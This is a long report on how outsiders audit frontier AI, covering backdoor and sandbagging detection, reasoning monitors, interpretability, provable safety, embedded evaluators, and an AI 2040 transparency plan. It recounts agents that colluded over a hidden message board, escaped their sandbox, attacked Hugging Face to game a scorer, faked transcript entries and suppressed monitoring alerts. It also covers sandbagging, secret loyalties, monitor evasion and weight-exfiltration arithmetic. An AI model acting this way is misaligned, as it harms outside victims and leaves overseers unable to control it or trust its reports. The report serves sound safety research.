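In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of versions of one model, then trained a small add-on that makes each version describe its own behaviour. An auditor who has the weights can attach the add-on to a new version and ask it what is unusual about its behaviour. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench attempts, against 53% with the next-best tool they compared. AuditBench now reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the real advantage may be very small. The rebuilt version of Anthropic's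 model reported 16 of its 52 planted habits with the add-on and two without it. But it never stated the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

Shenoy and colleagues also measured false alarms. They used two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests. Ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the add-on, 33.0% of the two models' answers mentioned some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. If one model in 100 sandbags, one such answer raises the probability that the model being tested is sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%. An auditor can ask many times, but two sandbagging models are too few to show what rate to expect from a third.

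Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher had two hours to tell three models trained to sabotage the company's work from two harmless ones. Using the results of thousands of automated test conversations, the researcher got all five right, although both harmless models aroused some suspicion. The automated auditor alone singled out only one saboteur, because its summaries lost the examples of sabotage among thousands of others. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

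The most discouraging results come from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), in which Lamerton and Roger trained open-weight models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them if this would help the politician, and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors could only send prompts and read the responses. Five standard questioning techniques never succeeded, even when the auditors knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When the auditors knew which politician the model served, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%.

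Auditors who knew both facts could bring out the behaviour in 40 to 50% of automated conversations, but false alarms then became a serious problem. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations without loyalty training and in 40% with it, though each figure comes from only 20 conversations. Testing every combination of 100 possible principals and 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each, would also take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think access to the model's internals might help, but they didn't test this.

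### What a record of training adds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours can escape every efficient test. For testers who can see the weights, the result covers only certain simple kinds of model, not today's language models. It is therefore risky to rely entirely on inspecting the finished model.

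A verified record of training would let an auditor look for the training examples that planted a loyalty in a model, rather than for the loyalty's effects. With a working proof of training, which doesn't yet exist for frontier models, she would know that her list of training data was complete. Examples that teach loyalty to a politician would be on that list, often in plain language.

In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, checking the data worked much better than questioning the model. They had an AI monitor rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was poisoned.

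In practice the poisoned share could be far smaller. *AI Integrity* cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a back door in models with up to 13 billion weights. If those 250 were among 10 million documents, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.25% chance of containing one. A monitor could read all 10 million instead, but in the 3% test, two of about 97 harmless conversations also got the top rating. At that rate, the monitor would flag around 200,000 harmless documents.

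Poisoned data can also look harmless. Lamerton and Roger cite studies in which models picked up traits from such data, and they warn that this kind of poisoning might evade data checks entirely. The record would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the cryptographers' result includes a case in which the attacker uses the prescribed data and training method and controls only the randomness. To address this, the verifier could help choose the random numbers, as in the design for monitoring rival states' data centres.

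A training record helps least against scheming that nobody deliberately trained into the model. If ordinary training on ordinary data produces a model with dangerous goals of its own, no entry in the record will look suspicious.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many of the leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI, can search it for signs of bad intentions. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this check valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. One reason is that the written reasoning may not match what the model computes. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that reasoning models don't always describe their reasoning accurately. In October 2025, however, it found that monitoring both the reasoning and the output was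 enough to stop the models of the time from pursuing malicious tasks undetected.

The check has since become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought revealed less of its misbehaviour. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. One measure of this ability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to Forkast, a trade publication.

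OpenAI also gave reasons to be less worried. Its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so, and it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The fall in flags may mean that Astra behaves better, but a model that leaves fewer traces in its reasoning could also receive fewer flags. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

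Future models may be even harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same part of the network several times so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says the results show how important it is to develop audits that go beyond the chain of thought.

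### What interpretability can certify

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, an older essay on the subject, calls transparency the "least replaceable necessary condition" for a good outcome. It argues that developers who can't see how training changes a model's internal structure have to get that structure right on the first try.

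One recent tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether these descriptions contain enough information to identify the model's conversation. For each of 40 conversations, a checker used the description to compare a true account with eight taken from other conversations, and it preferred the true one every time. But anyone could have settled these cases by reading the conversation. The test didn't cover claims about the model's own processing, such as whether it was hiding something, which are the claims an auditor most needs.

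*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that these tools produce false claims, though improving the method reduced the number. It also found that training them longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

Interpretability can therefore give auditors leads, and a strong lead could justify delaying a release until someone has investigated it. But auditors can't yet use interpretability to certify that a model has no secret loyalty. To do that, they would need to know how often the tools miss one, and the AuditBench results suggest that the tools fail most often on the models best trained in concealment.

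### AI with mathematical proofs of safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose avoiding this problem by building AI that comes with a proof of safety. They argue that a proof is the only assurance that holds when the AI is much smarter than the people checking it, because no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. Finding the proof may take a very capable AI, but a short, simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. They also hope AI can translate what neural networks have learned into ordinary code, which is much easier to prove things about.

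This translation will probably work better for some skills than others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could write a program for steering a rocket but not one that reproduces how she recognises her mother.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework with three parts:

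- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen
- a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

Checking proofs already works well for some software. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), researchers attacked a system in which AI agents build verified programs. None of their five false proofs got past the checker. They also made 17 attempts to get round it, for example by editing the specification or writing tests that could never fail. Fourteen succeeded at first, but none did after the researchers closed the gaps. A back door that the specification permits would still get through unless someone reviewing the specification noticed it.

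An error in the world model is more dangerous because the proof can still be valid. Suppose an AI drives a delivery van at 10 metres per second, and the specification forbids it to hit a stationary obstacle. According to the world model, the sensors detect obstacles 15 metres ahead, and the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, then slow the van by at least 5 metres per second every second. The van travels 2 metres before the brakes respond and at most 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. It stops within 12 metres, so the verifier can prove that it will never hit the obstacle.

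On an icy morning, the brakes slow the van by only 2 metres per second every second. The van needs 2 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 27 metres to stop, and it crashes. Checking the proof again would not reveal the problem, because every step in it is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose addressing this with a world model that is deliberately cautious where possible, covering a wider range of effects than will actually occur. If the model allows for icy roads on which the van slows by only 1 metre per second every second, the proof fails at 10 metres per second but succeeds at 5, because the van then stops within 1 + 12.5 = 13.5 metres. They add that a world model need only describe what matters for the specification and the setting. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents keep improving their world models as they work, so that they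 can detect and correct departures from the specification.

This answer is convincing for brakes, because engineers know which conditions matter and can limit them, but much less so for a general-purpose model that talks to millions of people. Proving that M will never help anyone seize power would require a precise definition of seizing power and a model of how every reader might act on M's answers. Even for the physical world, sound models "remain challenging to construct", according to the Singapore Consensus. For now, such proofs seem better suited to the simpler machinery around an AI, such as the program that checks a proof or the fixed circuit in a network tap, than to the AI itself.

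## What can outsiders check at AI companies today, and has exposure changed their conduct?

Outsiders still rely mainly on people rather than proofs to learn what goes on inside an AI company. They read what the company publishes, test its models, question its staff and, in a few cases, spend weeks working in its offices. The company decides what to show them and usually has a say in what they can make public.

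### Five kinds of access

Outsiders can check the least when they have only a company's published claims, because they can assess its reasoning but not verify its facts. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has done much of the outside checking so far. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before it can do all of that research.

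Outsiders can also test a model that is already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists early 2025 tests of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took no part in them. Nobody can forbid such tests, but they leave out unreleased models and may not reveal much about released ones either. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings of the test.

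A company may instead answer an evaluator's questions in confidence and then decide which answers the evaluator can publish. METR's Frontier Risk Report, described below, relied partly on this arrangement.

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each embedded one researcher at OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers, who were escorted and used devices that never left the premises, saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI got a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers weren't free to disclose OpenAI's redactions, and they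 hadn't verified OpenAI's claim that it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards.

Continuous access to records would be stronger, since an evaluator who is always there may notice things nobody thought to show her. An arrangement at Anthropic comes closest. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, the six have company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Anthropic compares this to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is a little flattering, because Anthropic could end the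 arrangement, while a bank can't remove its inspectors.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading such checks. At Level 1, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires auditors to see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Level 4, which The Decoder describes as "treaty-grade", would let auditors rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

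The table places real cases on this scale. The placements are rough, because the levels also depend on how much of the company an audit covers.

| Kind of access | Case | Approximate level | What outsiders still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published claims | Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 | Below 1 | The facts behind the argument |
| Public models | METR's tests of DeepSeek's models | At most 1 | Everything about unreleased models |
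| Questions, with company redactions | METR's Frontier Risk Report | 1, with some features of 2 | That the answers are true and complete |
| Embedded evaluators | The summer pilot at OpenAI | Between 1 and 2, for one system | That the company has fixed what they found |
| Continuous access | METR at Anthropic | Perhaps 2 | That nothing important lies outside the systems they can see |

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

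Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR tested the most capable models these companies were using internally. It also asked for information outsiders normally can't see, such as how staff used AI agents, how the company monitored those agents and how the agents had misbehaved. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free use of the models.

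METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside a company, a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

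A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought the most advanced models would find it very hard to use the same tricks, because they had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

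This is much more than anyone could have learned from the companies' publications. Some of it still relies on the companies' own claims, including that they hadn't deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look readable. The report is also based on an assessment in February and March, so it doesn't cover later events. On 13 May, six days before it came out, agents in training at OpenAI began to find and answer notes that other agents had left in an internal software store.

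### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the exercises were impossible. Agents looked for ways to cheat, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
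| --- | --- | --- |
| 13–26 May | Agents build a message board in the software store, then exploit a flaw in the store to reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who see no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of the store | Incident responders, though their leaders don't recognise the importance of the message board |
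| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which doesn't know who is attacking |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but still not who did it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI follows up an internal alert and traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Everyone |

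Hugging Face, the victim, therefore told the public first. After the announcement, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI might have made the connection without Hugging Face's help, but probably not as quickly.

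The companies were slow to release details at first. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August.

The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an investigation by METR and Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

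The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had used the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had found the answers legitimately. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

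This is a lot of detail about a company's internal failure, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The investigation's scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact anything non-public and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that outsiders conducting such investigations be able to run all the models involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

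Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit they worried that a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. Any auditor who needs a company's invitation has the same problem.

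The records were open to some doubt. Agents had practised faking entries in their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained fakes, all small and obvious. By 19 July agents also had administrator control of the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI's machines had sent an outside witness a hash commitment for each message when it appeared, the investigators could have detected later changes, though not entries that were false from the start.

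Three people couldn't read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. They didn't catch these agents lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if the agents had lied.

### Victims who may never notice

Hugging Face detected its intruders and announced the attack. In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the government only months later. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI itself reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during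 testing, though that figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

Outsiders can't tell how many further incidents OpenAI missed, or how many similar ones other companies have had. A victim with good security staff can independently check what a company says about itself, but only if the AI leaves traces the victim can recognise.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

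Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first US law regulating developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report on the risks of new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of the law's definition of a critical incident concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it isn't clear that a company would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and Illinois has binding rules of its own. Neither California's law nor New York's gives independent evaluators a right to enter a company.

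California's lawsuit relies on older and broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins, companies' published claims will be more credible, because companies will know that a court may hold them to what they write. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says that Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has been open about the incident. No court has ruled yet.

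The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

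Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised the same. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The later agreement with METR avoids this conflict.

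OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, the day California sued. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will take part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

Apollo, whose terms are the most detailed, will send a team for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further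 condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation shouldn't have the final say over much of the investigation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and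 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right that the terms don't match the promise. But the terms allow Apollo to report what it couldn't check, so readers will know at least some of what went unchecked. The researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot could not freely report what they couldn't check.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear could make interviews less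 useful.

### Did exposure change what companies do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the summer's disclosures. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Axios reported that OpenAI had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models broke into three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in late September OpenAI stopped further training and use of its most capable models with tools, after an agent got past its internet controls. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

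Publicity may explain part of this, and OpenAI's history offers some support for that view. In early July, when only its staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, OpenAI resumed testing within two days. It paused training for two weeks in August, when what its agents had done was public knowledge.

But OpenAI had also learned much more by August. Its leaders hadn't understood the message board in July, and its agents had since attacked another company. Even if nobody outside had found out, OpenAI would have had reason to stop and repair its test environment before its agents caused a worse accident. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, which could explain the decision without any public pressure. OpenAI also faced investigations and the prospect of lawsuits, so it's hard to separate the effect of exposure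 from the effect of fearing legal penalties. And outsiders know only about the pauses that companies chose to announce.

The clearest change is in what companies disclose. Before July, no outside team had published anything like the METR and Redwood investigation, and by November both leading American companies had signed agreements with embedded evaluators. It's less clear that their systems have become safer. The September incident happened after OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, and in early October the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

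There is also no good evidence yet that companies have slowed down. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Amodei had called for a slower pace while METR was still collecting its data. The estimate largely reflects progress made before that call, so it doesn't prove that he ignored his own advice.

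Outsiders can't check the estimate very well either. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster too. The argument is serious, though it also suits Anthropic commercially.

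### A lesson from restaurant kitchens

Economists have studied disclosure for much longer in other industries, and one of its best-known successes is doubtful. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C, based on official inspections. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Compared with the rest of California, the county also had 20% fewer hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Supporters of disclosure have cited the result ever since.

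Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and new data on reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method showed an "effect" in other Southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading. Illness did fall, but there was no longer good evidence that the grades had caused it.

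The AI incidents of summer 2026 may have been a temporary spike, like the earlier salmonella outbreak. If companies report fewer incidents in 2027, the disclosures may be the reason, or the spike may simply have ended. A fair test would need to compare these companies with others that faced less exposure, as Ho and colleagues did with neighbouring counties.

It would also need to account for better monitoring, which AI companies say they are introducing. Suppose a company has 80 incidents in one year and notices a quarter of them, so it reports 20. The next year it has only 40 incidents, but improved monitoring catches half of them, so it reports 20 again. Its reports would show no progress even though incidents had halved. A company that let its monitoring decay could appear to improve while becoming more dangerous, so outsiders need to know how thoroughly a company looks for incidents as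 well as how many it finds.

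## Would publishing nearly all frontier AI research prevent takeovers and power grabs?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide how much their embedded evaluators may see. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants governments to take that decision from the companies and make nearly all frontier AI research public.

The group became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything) ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice-President JD Vance read it. The AI Futures Project names Thomas Larsen as lead author of the sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out in July 2026. The sequel is also a year-by-year scenario, but the announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez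 and Cox (2026), who published an interview with project head Daniel Kokotajlo, report that its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did happen.

### The deal behind Plan A

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't stepped in. They halt large-scale AI research for about six months and negotiate. Companies then resume training under joint rules that require them to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

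The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would control the chips. They would jointly supervise the supply of new chips, trace existing ones (about 98.5% of them, by the plan's estimate) and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace, and each would regulate its own companies. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

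If the deal collapsed after a few years, the race would restart with far more chips than before. The plan therefore gives each side the means to destroy the other's new data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches that the rival would control. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

Plan A relies on publicity to identify research that is too dangerous to allow, because network taps and audits can only show how each side uses its chips. If everyone can see the research, anyone can object to it, and governments can then negotiate a ban on it.

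### Four ways to handle research secrets

The authors prefer total research transparency to three other options. All four are meant to let the two governments verify their deal, to protect model weights from foreign spies, and to let the public keep using advanced models.

| Option | What leaves the research data centres | Who can judge whether a new model is safe | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
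| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results, but not the weights or much of the training data | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models, reports that both governments have approved, and the researchers themselves | Researchers and auditors inside, plus readers of the reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only | Researchers and auditors inside | 14% |
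| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale AI research is banned | There are no new models to judge | None |

The finished models go only to other secure data centres, which run them for customers. The authors describe the percentages as their own very rough guesses and note that they aren't security experts.

An algorithm here is a method for building or training a model, and researchers can often memorise it. Filtered transparency would therefore still leak nearly half of the progress, because researchers go home and can talk. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting them off from the outside world. But outsiders would then learn so little that they would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

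A shutdown is the easiest option to check, because inspectors can count and visit chips without seeing anyone's code. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one co-author says a shutdown might even be better than Plan A. The team's main worry is that the ban would eventually break down before anyone had worked out how to make AI safe.

### How total research transparency would work

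The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run only approved models, for chatbots, robots and most other uses. Anyone can send any request, but only verified answers from the models can leave. The plan also limits how much of this use can stay private, which creates other dangers. Research data centres train new models and run experiments, including those that AI systems carry out themselves. They are riskier because AI that improves AI could set off runaway progress there. Tech companies would still own and run them, side by side on large campuses, while American and Chinese auditors made sure that each company logged its work.

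The logs would go into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, records of the models' internal activity, some datasets and some training settings. Nobody can look inside it directly, including the company's own staff.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the AI's written reasoning. Only people inside the security boundary can read it directly.
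- The public database records everything that enters or leaves the research data centre, and anyone can read it.

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a company's new training method makes its models more deceptive. She could request the code, or ask an AI inside the data centre to search the internal database and write her a report. Her request and the answer would appear in the public database. She could also rent chips in the data centre and experiment on half-trained versions of the model, with the same access as the company's researchers, though neither she nor they could remove the weights from it.

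All the answers would share a connection that carries only about 1 megabyte per second. A continuous auction would set the order of requests. Everyone would get a free copy of whatever the winning bidder has released, so people with no money to bid would benefit too. However, a rich company might try to delay an embarrassing answer by outbidding the person who asked for it.

### What the cap on outgoing data protects

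A connection capped at 1 megabyte per second could carry 86.4 gigabytes a day, or about 29 million pages of plain text. The cap would therefore hardly slow the release of code and reports. It is meant to protect the weights, which are much larger.

At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 11.6 days to send. A thief who first rounded the weights to half as many digits would need less than six days. Alexander's claim that smuggling out the weights over the network would take decades can't be right for a model of this size if the thief can use the whole connection. It would be about right if he could hide stolen data in only a thousandth of the traffic, because the theft would then take 32 years. If he could use a hundredth, it would take just over three years.

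So the cap only delays theft, and the length of the delay depends on the other safeguards. Nobody could simply request the weights, so a thief would have to disguise them as ordinary reports or code. Outsiders could search the public database for disguised weights. But because the database is public, the thief's accomplice could also download the files without attracting attention.

A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that the plan aims for 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of computing power has been verified, but gives no comparable figure for how much data someone could hide in the monitored channels. Without that figure, it's hard to say whether the weights would be safe for weeks or for decades.

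### Which benefits need full publicity?

The paper predicts that total research transparency would reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a few people use it to take power. Some of the benefits it lists depend on making the research fully public, but confidential auditors with good access might provide the others nearly as well.

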